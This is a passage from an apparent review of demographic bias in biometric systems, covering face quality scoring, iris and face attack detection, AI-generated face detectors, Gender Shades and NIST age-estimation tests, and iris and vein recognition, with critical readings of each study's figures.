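They did not analyse sex, although both datasets record it. Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, partly filled this gap with a larger set of scorers and three recognition models. Scorers designed for faces strongly favoured white people of either sex, while general-purpose measures of image quality seemed less biased. Babnik and Štruc also traced much of the bias to the recognition model.

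A lower quality score for one group may still be a correct prediction. If quality means how well the system will recognise a picture, and the system recognises Black faces less well, an accurate scorer has to give them lower scores. Terhörst and colleagues suggest either a scorer that does not adapt to demographic bias or a recognition model without the bias. Only the unbiased recognition model would remove the cause, because the scorer would let more people through to the comparison, where some of them would then fail.

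### Whether low scores still predict failures

Rejecting a picture for its quality makes sense only if the comparison would probably have failed. NIST tests quality-scoring algorithms by discarding the lowest-scoring pictures and measuring how much the false non-match rate (FNMR) falls among the rest. *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* illustrates this with eight mated pairs, three of which fail to match. Discarding the three lowest-quality pairs removes two failures and one successful match, so the FNMR falls from three in eight to one in five. The remaining failure has the third-highest quality.

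According to Daon's company page *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, the August 2025 image quality test started from an FNMR of 1% for 15 leading recognition algorithms. Discarding the 5% of pictures that Daon's algorithm scored lowest for quality cut this to 0.30%, the best result among 56 entries. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* also reports that Daon came first, on a dataset that pairs border entry photographs with visa photographs.

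Out of 1,000 such pictures, about 10 would fail to match. Daon's algorithm discards 50, and about 3 of the remaining 950 fail. So about 7 of the discarded pictures would have failed, a rate of 1 in 7, compared with about 1 in 330 for the pictures it keeps. But the other 43 would have matched, so six out of seven people asked for a new picture would not have needed one.

The ratio of good pictures discarded to bad ones gets worse as recognition improves. With an initial FNMR of 0.1%, even a perfect scorer that discarded 5% of pictures would throw away 49 good ones for each bad one. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency have found that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

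If a quality scorer marks down one demographic group, members of that group will have to provide more unnecessary second pictures. Women may face a similar problem with fingerprints when offices set a minimum score. Daon's figures cover all travellers together, so they don't show whether some groups had to provide more unnecessary pictures than others.

Software that identifies a specific fault in a face image may be more useful than software that gives only a single quality score, because the person can correct the fault. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, tested algorithms designed to detect particular defects, such as a turned head or an uneven background, and found that all of them had some success.

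### Attack detection for the iris

PAD can make two errors. It can miss an attack, which leaves the person whom the attacker imitates less protected, or it can raise a false alarm about a genuine user, which shuts that user out. (The standard names are attack presentation classification error rate, APCER, and bona fide presentation classification error rate, BPCER.)

Fang, Damer and colleagues (2020) describe *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* as the first analysis of demographic bias in PAD for any modality. It is the only iris study in the 2020 survey's table. They used 5,100 images of 330 people, some of whom wore patterned contact lenses, which counted as attacks. They tested one older detector based on hand-designed texture features (LBP) and two based on neural networks.

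| Detector | Missed attacks, men | Missed attacks, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 12.7% | 8.5% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 8.1% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16 | 12.4% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that women are significantly less protected than men is stronger than the table supports. LBP missed fewer attacks by women than by men, and its clear disadvantage for women was in false alarms. The two neural networks missed a larger share of women's attacks, but the test set held only 130 attack images of women. The networks missed 12 and 21 of these, and would have missed about 11 and 16 at the men's rates. Differences of one and five images could easily be due to chance.

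The study gives better evidence about training data. When VGG-16 was trained only on men's data, it missed 71% of women's attacks and 18% of men's. When it was trained only on women's data, it missed all of the men's attacks and 13% of the women's. A detector can therefore fail badly on a group missing from its training data.

Fang and colleagues could not study race or age because the database had no attack images of Black or Asian people and its age groups were too uneven. Agarwal (2023) later returned to the question in *Misclassifications of Contact Lens Iris PAD Algorithms*, using a larger database balanced by gender. Combining classifiers that take gender into account narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes and improved overall accuracy.

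### Attack detection for the face

The main study of sex bias in face attack detection is *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which had to combine six datasets. Five annotators labelled the sex of 947 people by hand, along with features such as beards, glasses and make-up. The researchers then trained four detectors on both sexes. The table shows equal error rates, meaning the error rates at the point where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent.

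| Detector | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| LBP | 11.1% | 17.7% |
| ResNet50 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepPixBis | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| LMFD-PAD | 1.9% | 2.6% |

All four algorithms did worse on women, but for the three neural networks the difference was less than one percentage point. Each group's rate is calculated at that group's own threshold, not at a common one. In further tests, the gap depended on which group's data was used to set the threshold.

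Training only on men widened the gap for the neural networks. For example, DeepPixBis then had an error rate of 3.5% on women and 1.3% on men. Training only on women made all four detectors worse for both sexes. Fang and colleagues infer that detectors learn better features from men, but the training set had about twice as many samples of men as of women, which alone could explain the result.

Hair, beards and glasses, rather than sex itself, may explain the difference in error rates between men and women. Most of the detectors made more errors on people with glasses, fringes or long hair and fewer on people with beards. DeepPixBis had an error rate of 0.4% on people with beards and 1.4% on people without. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these features are too closely correlated with sex, and with each other, to separate their effects.

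Their remedy mixes patches from pictures of different groups during training, so that the detector relies less on who the person is. It lowered the error rates of all three neural networks for both sexes. The gap between the sexes narrowed for two of them and stayed about the same for ResNet50. The study does not cover race or age.

Most work on race uses CeFA, a dataset with 500 African, 500 Central Asian and 500 East Asian people. *CASIA-SURF CeFA* (Liu, 2021) introduced the dataset and reported that leading detectors had an average error at least 8% higher for Central Asian than for East Asian people.

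*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, 2026) trained newer detectors on African and East Asian faces and tested them on those two groups and on Central Asian faces. The most accurate network, DeiT-S, raised false alarms for 0.7% of genuine African images, 0.5% of East Asian ones and 2.9% of Central Asian ones. An older network, ResNet18, raised them for 10.4% of the Central Asian images. DeiT-S missed 0.6% of attacks in the African and East Asian groups and none in the Central Asian group. It was therefore more likely to classify images as attacks in the group it was not trained on, and a lower threshold would have reduced those false alarms but missed some attacks.

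The near-equality between African and East Asian people is less impressive than it looks because Ntung and colleagues brightened African subjects' images and raised their contrast more than they did for other subjects. A bank's app could do the same only by asking for or guessing the customer's ethnicity. Ntung and colleagues also report an 83% reduction in the gap relative to earlier work, but this compares a gap in average error with a gap in accuracy. They do not report results by sex or age.

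Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2022), in *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing*, studied false alarms from one detector at varying thresholds and found that it could treat racial groups unequally even when their average scores did not differ. One group's scores may be more spread out, which puts more of its members on the wrong side of the threshold.

All of these detectors are academic. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial ones on pictures that 634 volunteers took with three models of phone. The vendors had aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. On each product's worst phone, the rate stayed below 3% for seven of the nine in office light, for four when an app took the picture automatically, and for only one in dim light. In dim light, one product flagged 66% of genuine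 users as attacks on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung.

Effects of this size are much larger than the differences between men and women in the academic tests. As with poor fingerprints, poor lighting at home or a phone that a product handles badly could give one group more false alarms even if the software treats every face alike. Howard and colleagues recorded age, race and sex and measured skin tone with a colorimeter, so they could have examined this, but they pooled all the volunteers in the error rates they tabulated.

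### What remains of the gap found in 2020

When Drozdowski and colleagues wrote that PAD had barely been investigated, their table covered three of the 21 combinations of modality and covariate: sex and race for the face, and sex for the iris. The later PAD studies described here cover only these combinations. They provide much better evidence, with larger datasets, separate error rates and some tests of remedies, but none gives error rates by age for face PAD or by race for iris PAD, and none tests PAD for fingerprints, voice, veins, palms or gait.

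The missing age results matter most for remote identity checks, where older people may be less used to taking selfies. The research gap on demographic bias in PAD has been partly filled for the face, only slightly for the iris and not at all for other modalities. Even for the face, the evidence is more about academic detectors than the products people have to use.

### Blended and AI-generated faces

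A passport photograph that blends two people's faces, called a morph, may match both, so passport offices and border agencies want software that detects morphs. *Algorithmic Fairness in Face Morphing Attack Detection* (2021) was an early study of bias in such software, but little research seems to have followed.

Bias can also enter through the recognition system that a morph is meant to deceive. In their iris paper, Fang and colleagues cite an experiment by Garcia and colleagues in which morphs succeeded much more often for Asian women. This fits the high false match rates that NIST found for East Asian faces. Even if a detector caught the same share of morphs in every group, the ones it missed would still succeed more often for Asian women.

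Researchers have studied AI-generated faces far more closely. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.2 million generated or manipulated faces and 400,000 real ones, and trained and tested 12 detectors on them. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps between groups across the 12 detectors, in percentage points.

| Gap between groups | Skin tone | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
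| In accuracy | 0.9–4.4 | 1.0–1.8 | 2.9–11.9 |
| In error rates (the larger of the two gaps) | 2.6–19.9 | 3.2–6.3 | 5.4–47.5 |

The detectors look much fairer in the first row than in the second. About three-quarters of the pictures are fake, so a detector can have high overall accuracy even if it makes many errors on one group's real faces. Overall, the detectors labelled between 11% and 20% of real faces as fake.

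They made this mistake more often for women than for men, and more often for people with light skin than those with darker skin. The second result reverses the usual pattern in face recognition. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the dataset, in which the three lightest of ten skin tones account for less than 1% of faces. But women make up about half of the dataset, so a shortage of pictures cannot explain their higher error rate.

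The gaps are largest for age, but the age labels are the least reliable. Software assigned most of the labels, and a generated face has no true age to check them against. On samples chosen because they were probably difficult, the age labels matched the majority of three human judges 77% to 86% of the time. The study uses skin tone instead of race.

Lin and colleagues also tested the 12 detectors on a separate set of real faces from people who had reported their own gender. The detectors wrongly classified between 7% and 32% of these faces as fake. UnivFD, which had the smallest gap in error rates between skin tones on the original data, performed worst on the new faces and had the largest gap between the sexes, at 7.6 percentage points. A detector chosen for its fairness on one dataset may therefore be less fair than the alternatives for the people it is used on.

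## Algorithms that classify sex, race and age

The best-known study of demographic bias in face software tested sex classifiers, which are programs that take one photograph and return "female" or "male". It did not test face detection or recognition.

### One photograph, one label

A classifier's answer is right or wrong for a single picture, so the basic measure of bias is the share of each group that it mislabels. That share still depends on a threshold. IBM's sex classifier, for example, scored each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male) and split the scores at 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would correct some errors on women and create new ones on men.

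Classifiers and recognition algorithms also learn to use different features. A sex classifier has to disregard the differences between women that a recognition algorithm uses to tell them apart. Very short hair might therefore cause a classifier to misclassify a woman without making her harder to recognise.

A wrong sex, race or age label can insult a customer or lock an adult out of a website, whereas a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest.

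### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new test set for *Gender Shades* because existing ones contained so few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. The new set has one official portrait of each of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Most of these countries rank high for the share of women in parliament. The portraits are easy to classify because the lighting is steady and the subjects face the camera.

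A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Labels based on photographs can easily be off by one type, so Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They labeled each person's sex based on names, titles and appearance.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the classifiers mislabelled.

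| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls its accuracy figure the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" answers that were correct. The numbers only add up if it is the share of each group classified correctly, so the paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures.)

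Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Analysing the errors by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on only the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of good and consistent quality. The classifiers mislabelled 24% to 36% of the darker women and none of the lighter women. There were only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as 10%, still far below the rate for darker women.

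A second confounder, continent, is harder to remove. About 97% of the darker people sat in African parliaments and 87% of the lighter people in Nordic ones. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

### What changed after the audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, but there are no earlier figures to show whether Amazon and Kairos had also improved.

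The gains could also have been specific to the test. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* that the portraits were public and that companies may in effect have trained on them. They tested Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers and one of their own on the portraits and on MORPH, whose pictures resemble police mugshots. The table converts their accuracy figures to error rates.

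| Classifier | Pictures | Darker or Black women | Darker or Black men | Lighter or White women | Lighter or White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | portraits | 4.1% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | portraits | 3.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues' own | portraits | 19.6% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | MORPH | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | MORPH | 7.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
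| Qiu and colleagues' own | MORPH | 17.2% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 0.7% |

Microsoft's improvement carried over to MORPH. Amazon's error rate for Black women was twice as high on MORPH as on the portraits. This could mean that Amazon trained its algorithm on the portraits, but it could equally mean that MORPH's pictures are harder to classify. On the portraits, Microsoft had come to mislabel darker-skinned men more often than any other group, at a slightly higher rate than in 2017.

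Qiu and colleagues trained the third classifier on about 466,000 pictures from eight public datasets, without the portraits, and it showed much the same pattern as the 2017 products. Companies can evidently shrink the gap, but a developer who trains only on the standard public data will probably reproduce it.

### Skin, hair and facial structure

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues looked for the cause of the unequal accuracy in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). Most of them worked at IBM Research, part of one of the audited companies. They assembled a near-copy of the portrait set. In this copy, IBM's August 2018 classifier mislabelled 17.5% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.5% of any other group.

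The researchers first changed only skin brightness, using two methods. One shifted all skin pixels by the same amount. The other, slower and more realistic, matched the spread of skin brightness to that of another face. Of 212 dark-skinned women, 5 were classified correctly only after lightening by the first method and 9 only after lightening by the second. Darkening the skin in images of the 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second.

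Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for dark-skinned women as a whole, but the classifier had originally mislabelled only about 37 of them, and the more realistic lightening corrected about a quarter of those errors. Skin colour is probably a minor but not negligible cause.

Hair looked like a more promising explanation, because 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. IBM's classifier was right for 75% of short-haired dark-skinned women and 92% of long-haired ones. But the figures for light-skinned women were 90% and 99.5%, so a gap remained between women with hair of the same length. Muthukumar and colleagues then trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. With the better of two sets of features, accuracy was still only about 80% for dark-skinned women, against more than 95% for everyone else.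 This rules out hair as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much IBM's classifier relied on it.

In the last experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues tested which parts of a face were enough for a classifier to label it "female". Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with make-up. The researchers infer that differences in facial structure between ethnic groups cause the gap. The evidence for this is the weakest of the three, because they could not inspect IBM's classifier and used a simpler one, which correctly classified only 70.5% of dark-skinned women. They also never altered the structure of a face, as they had altered its skin, to see whether the label changed.

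### How a study of labels became evidence about recognition

The press almost immediately treated *Gender Shades*, a study of gender classification, as a study of face recognition. Qiu and colleagues cite a *New York Times* headline, "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and a similar one in *New Scientist*. The introduction to *Gender Shades* made the confusion easy, because it opens with the risk that software will misidentify a suspect in security footage and notes that US police face recognition networks include at least 117 million Americans. The conclusion is more careful and leaves verification and identification to future work.

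Academic papers have misreported the results in other ways. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) presents the South African figures for darker women as figures for the whole dataset.

Researchers could not have tested recognition properly with the portraits, because with only one picture per person there are no mated pairs from which to calculate a false non-match rate.

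Qiu and colleagues tested whether faces that sex classifiers mislabel are also more prone to recognition errors. They used three sex classifiers and two recognition algorithms on MORPH, comparing pictures within each of four groups (Black and White women and men). When a classifier had mislabelled one of two strangers, the pair had lower similarity scores on average and was less likely to produce a false match, perhaps because a mislabelled woman, for example, looks less like other women. Pairs in which both pictures were mislabelled scored higher, but they were rare. Among Black women, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled both pictures in about 430,000 pairs and one picture in 22 million.

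Mated pairs showed the opposite pattern. People whose pictures had a mix of correct and incorrect labels got lower scores when their own pictures were compared with each other, which led to more false non-matches. This is possibly because their appearance varied more from picture to picture.

Misclassification was therefore associated with recognition errors, but mostly with false rejections. Wrongful arrests, the harm people usually cite *Gender Shades* to illustrate, result from false matches. NIST's recognition tests are better evidence for that harm because they measured false matches directly. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that three products sold in 2017 performed poorly on dark-skinned women at a task they were advertised to perform, and that average accuracy had concealed this.

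### People whom two labels leave out

All these error rates are based on the assumption that everyone is either female or male and that a tester can tell which. Buolamwini and Gebru call this view of gender reductionist and note that it does not address transgender identities. They used two labels because the products did, although neither label is correct for a non-binary person. None of the companies documented whether its labels referred to biological sex or gender identity, so there is no agreed correct label for scoring the software on some transgender people.

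Better training data cannot resolve this objection. A classifier could score 100% on the portraits and still mislabel everyone whose gender differs from what strangers assume, because the labels came partly from strangers' assumptions. Adding a third label wouldn't help much, since a photograph doesn't show how somebody identifies. A company that needs to know a customer's gender can ask, and many uses don't require it.

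The practical argument for auditing with two labels is that companies sell two-label classifiers anyway, and the errors on darker-skinned women would have stayed hidden without these audits. But the audits give no separate results for the people most exposed to misgendering.

Race labels have a similar weakness. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race partly because racial categories change between countries and over time. Qiu and colleagues describe FairFace, a training set whose race, sex and age labels are online workers' judgments from pictures. The error rate of a race classifier trained and tested on such labels measures how often it disagrees with people judging race by appearance.

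### Age checks

Age is easier to verify, because most people have a recorded date of birth. Age classification also now has the most commercial and legal importance. According to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026), a growing number of laws require online services to know roughly how old their users are. In January 2025 the British regulator Ofcom listed facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective, and ruled out just asking users for their age.

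Following this demand, research began to fill the 2020 survey's gap on age classification. NIST had tested age estimators in 2014 but did not open its current test until 2023. The first report from that test, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), covered six algorithms, and the August 2025 update covers 33.

The usual measure of accuracy in age estimation is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. On good photographs from US immigration offices, the 33 algorithms had errors of 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24. NIST found in 2024 that errors were almost always higher for female faces.

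An age check needs a different measure, because only some misses matter. Since estimates are imprecise, a website with a limit of 18 might admit only people whom the software judges to be 25 or older, and ask everyone else for a document. NIST calls this policy Challenge 25. A false positive is then a minor whom the software lets through, and a false negative is an adult whom it sends for a further check. (Neither has anything to do with false matches.)

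The false positive rate rises steeply with age. In the August 2025 report, the rate for Yoti's newest algorithm, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth, was 1.0% at age 14 and 6.7% at 17. The rates for Idemia's newest algorithm were 0.1% and 1.9%. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls than for boys, although the mix of ages may have differed between the sexes.

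Results for 17-year-olds alone avoid that problem. The table shows how often five of the algorithms estimated their age as 25 or older, by sex and region of birth.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
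| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

The margins of error reach five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences affect different groups depending on the algorithm. Innovatrics' algorithm had trouble mainly with East African girls, and Dermalog's with girls from East Asia and Eastern Europe. Neurotechnology's second version corrected most of the first version's errors on East Africans but was no more accurate on East Asians. A buyer therefore can't assume that the groups with the most false matches in face recognition are also the ones whose ages the software gets wrong.

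Which group is worse off depends on the error. If software overestimates the ages of girls from one region, it protects fewer of them, but it probably also spares more young women from that region a document check. Raising the challenge age protects more minors but wrongly challenges more adults. Rijo reports that moving it from 25 to 31 cut one company's overall false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3% but raised the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8.2% to 19.9%.

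Algorithms can also be much less accurate for an individual than for their group on average. Rijo describes a NIST test that used a man's daily self-portraits, taken over a decade. All six of the original algorithms overestimated his age by around five years.

Results from 2026 are better. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February an algorithm from ROC had the lowest mean absolute error yet for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. The same publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May average errors and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest entries. The lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. Entrust's algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0% for women and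 12.8% for men, which were among the lowest NIST had recorded for either sex. It wrongly challenged men about twice as often as women, so error rates are not always higher for women.

No age estimation algorithm ranks first for every demographic group. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings still changed with demographic group, image resolution and threshold.

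### Emotion, and traits other than the face

Apart from one palmprint study, the 2020 survey lists no work on classifying people from traits other than the face, such as the iris or the periocular region (the area around the eye). Few services depend on such classifiers, so unequal accuracy would do limited harm for now. The greater risk may be to privacy, if a program could infer sex or race from an iris image that someone supplied only to prove their identity.

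Emotion classifiers are a more serious omission, because companies already sell them. Buolamwini and Gebru mention the company Affectiva, as well as software marketed as detecting criminal tendencies from a face, whose customers include governments. The 2020 survey's categories do not separate emotion from other labels, and Kotwal and Marcel exclude the subject. Emotion classifiers are also harder to test for bias than age estimators, because no document records what a person felt in a picture the way a passport records a date of birth. If the people who label the test pictures misread one group's expressions, a classifier that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

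## Iris, voice, vein, palm and gait recognition

The table in Drozdowski and colleagues' 2020 survey lists one study of vein recognition, one of palmprint recognition and none of iris, voice or gait recognition. It omits some work on iris recognition and probably more on voice recognition.

### How iris recognition works

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a texture that differs from person to person and even between one person's two eyes. An iris camera usually illuminates the eye with near-infrared light, which people can barely see. Software then finds the inner and outer edges of the ring, converts the texture into a code and measures how much two codes differ, so a low score means a match.

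Demographic traits could affect several of these steps. Drooping eyelids or narrow eye openings hide part of the iris, and mascara can make its edge harder to find. Pigment hides much of the texture in brown eyes under visible light, but it matters less under near-infrared light.

### NIST's iris test

The largest comparison of iris recognition errors between demographic groups appears to be *IREX IX Part One* (Quinn, Grother and Matey, 2018). It tested 46 algorithms from 13 companies and universities on about 674,000 images of 260,809 people, which a government agency had collected in the field between 2007 and 2015. With both eyes, the most accurate algorithm had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.57% at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000.

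Sex made a significant difference for some algorithms, but the direction varied. Most of the differences were in false non-matches. One developer's algorithms falsely rejected women twice as often as men, while other developers' algorithms did better on women. Two algorithms from the company Aware did better on men, but its two later ones did better on women. If women's irises were inherently harder to recognise, most algorithms should have done worse on them, so the cause is more likely to be the software or how it handles things like mascara.

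Eye colour had a more consistent effect. Twenty-seven algorithms seemed to do better on light eyes (blue, green or grey) and 13 on dark eyes (brown or black), though the difference was often small. The most accurate algorithms tended to do slightly better on light eyes. But not all the algorithms are independent of each other. Early entries from Tiger IT and Decatur did much better on dark eyes, and both companies' later entries did better on light ones. The two companies' templates also had identical average sizes, to the byte, so they probably used the same feature extractor.

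The algorithms tended to do best on White people and worst on Asian people, with exceptions. At the same threshold, most algorithms had fewer false rejections but more false matches for White people than for Asian people. In face recognition, by contrast, Asian people usually have more false matches than White people. Most algorithms also falsely matched light eyes more often than dark ones. This may reflect the same racial difference, since most people with light eyes are White.

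The groups differed greatly in size.

| Group | Mated comparisons | Non-mated comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30,000 | 65 million |
| Black | 6,216 | 3.5 million |
| Asian | 2,858 | 2.2 million |
| Dark eyes | 32,000 | 71 million |
| Light eyes | 8,000 | 2 million |

An FNMR of 2% for Asian people would be based on about 57 failed comparisons, with a margin of error of at least half a percentage point either way. Small gaps in FNMR between White and Asian people could therefore be due to chance, as Quinn and colleagues acknowledge. The label "Asian" in these records also covers everyone from East Asia to most of the Middle East.

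Quinn and colleagues offer two other explanations for the racial gap. Developers in Europe and the United States may have trained their algorithms mainly on White people's irises, although the algorithms from NEC, a Japanese company, also did better on White people. East Asian people also have smaller eye openings on average, which would leave less of the iris visible. A third possibility is that image quality differed between groups. The images came from many places over eight years, and if a site with a poor camera photographed more people from one group, that group would have more errors for reasons unrelated to its irises.

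The charts by sex use one eye at a time, although most iris cameras now capture both. Using a single eye roughly tripled the FNMR for most of the algorithms, so the gaps between the sexes may be smaller, in percentage points, in a working system that uses both eyes. The algorithms date from 2016 and 2017. ISO/IEC, whose report relies partly on this test, warns that biometric performance can improve tenfold within a few years, making older results obsolete.

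### Age and the NEXUS border programme

*IREX IX* has no results by age. The main data on age come from NEXUS, a programme in which approved travellers use iris recognition kiosks to cross the border between Canada and the United States. In *IREX VI*, Grother, Matey and colleagues (2013) analysed the records of up to 122,000 frequent travellers over as long as nine years. They found no evidence of widespread iris ageing, contrary to several smaller studies.

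That result concerns ageing and doesn't show whether systems make more errors on 70-year-olds than on 30-year-olds. Someone whose eyelids already drooped at enrolment could get poor scores from the first day that don't worsen over time.

*Analysis of the effect of ageing, age, and other factors on iris recognition performance* (Gorodnichy and Chumakov, 2019) used NEXUS scores to examine both ageing and age. It came out a year before the 2020 survey, so the survey's empty cell for age in iris verification was another omission. *Investigating Fairness of Ocular Biometrics Among Young, Middle-Aged, and Older Adults* (2021) covers age in ocular biometrics, a related modality that can use the skin around the eye as well as the iris.

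Border records cover far more people than a laboratory could recruit, but they can underestimate problems for the people the system serves worst. A traveller whom the kiosk keeps rejecting may stop using it, so the data no longer include her poor scores. Travellers also have to enrol first, which can be difficult for young children because most iris cameras are designed for adults.

*CASIA-Iris-Africa* (2023) introduces a large database of African irises. It notes that very few studies have examined racial bias in iris recognition and suggests that a lack of databases may be the reason. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (2023) uses a West African database to study how distinctive people's irises are, which affects how often the irises of different people falsely match.

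### Eye colour in visible light

Phone makers and app developers want to recognise irises with ordinary cameras, which use visible light. *Impact of Iris Pigmentation on Performance Bias in Visible Iris Verification Systems* (Sharma, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) compared blue and dark eyes using pictures from three phones. It tested Open-Iris, an open-source iris recognition system, and two general-purpose image networks adapted to irises. The table shows equal error rates.

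| Algorithm | Blue, iPhone 5S | Dark, iPhone 5S | Blue, Lumia 1020 | Dark, Lumia 1020 | Dark, Galaxy S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Iris | 0.24% | 4.86% | 0.82% | 8.00% | 9.16% |
| ViT-B | 8.94% | 12.53% | 14.11% | 18.10% | 17.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.18% | 17.74% | 19.53% | 17.23% | 24.13% |

Open-Iris made 10 to 20 times as many errors on images of dark eyes as on images of blue eyes taken with the same phone. ViT-B also did worse on dark eyes, while ResNet-50 did slightly better on them. However, ResNet-50 made so many errors on everyone that its results are weak evidence of how a usable product would perform.

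At a stricter threshold, with an FMR of 0.1%, the phone affected recognition as much as eye colour did. Open-Iris recognised 99% of blue eyes in the iPhone pictures and 92% in the Lumia pictures, but its recognition rate for dark eyes fell from 76% to 11%.

The study is small and has some errors. Sharma and colleagues report 58 people in total, but their protocol and percentages imply 58 in each set of pictures, and the same people cannot have both blue and dark eyes. Each set had only 348 mated comparisons, so an error rate of 0.24% corresponds to less than one failed comparison. One Galaxy result is also impossible because its recognition rate at a strict threshold is higher than the equal error rate allows at a looser one. The blue and dark eyes belonged to different people, so differences in lighting or focus could explain part of the gap.

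Even so, the gap for Open-Iris is too large to be explained by a few bad pictures, and it has a plausible physical cause. Melanin absorbs visible light, so a dark iris looks almost uniformly brown in a phone photo. Near-infrared light reveals more of the texture, which is consistent with *IREX IX*, where the differences between dark and light eyes were often small and sometimes favoured dark eyes. An app that works well on blue eyes in visible light could fail for most of the world's population, who have brown eyes.

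In the second part of *IREX IX*, NIST also found that false matches, which weaken security, were more common when both pictures were taken in visible light. Most algorithms were most accurate when both were taken in near-infrared light at 910 nanometres.

### Finger veins and a misleading null result

Vein scanners shine near-infrared light on a finger or palm. Blood absorbs the light, so the veins appear as dark lines. According to *MAGE-Vein* (2026), ageing reduces blood flow to the fingers, makes the vessels more twisted and thins the skin, while men and women differ in vessel width and haemoglobin concentration. The paper uses such differences to estimate age. If software can estimate age from a vein image, age must affect the image, though not necessarily recognition accuracy.

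In *Demographic Bias*, Drozdowski, Prommegger and colleagues (2020) tested whether vein recognition performs differently across demographic groups. They used four public datasets with 60 to 110 people each and five algorithms, including two that trace the vein pattern and one neural network. One dataset was too small to train the network, which left 19 combinations of dataset and algorithm, with equal error rates from 0.2% to 7.0%.

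For each combination, they compared the average scores of men and women and of different age groups, and calculated:

Z = difference between the two averages ÷ √(SD₁² + SD₂²)

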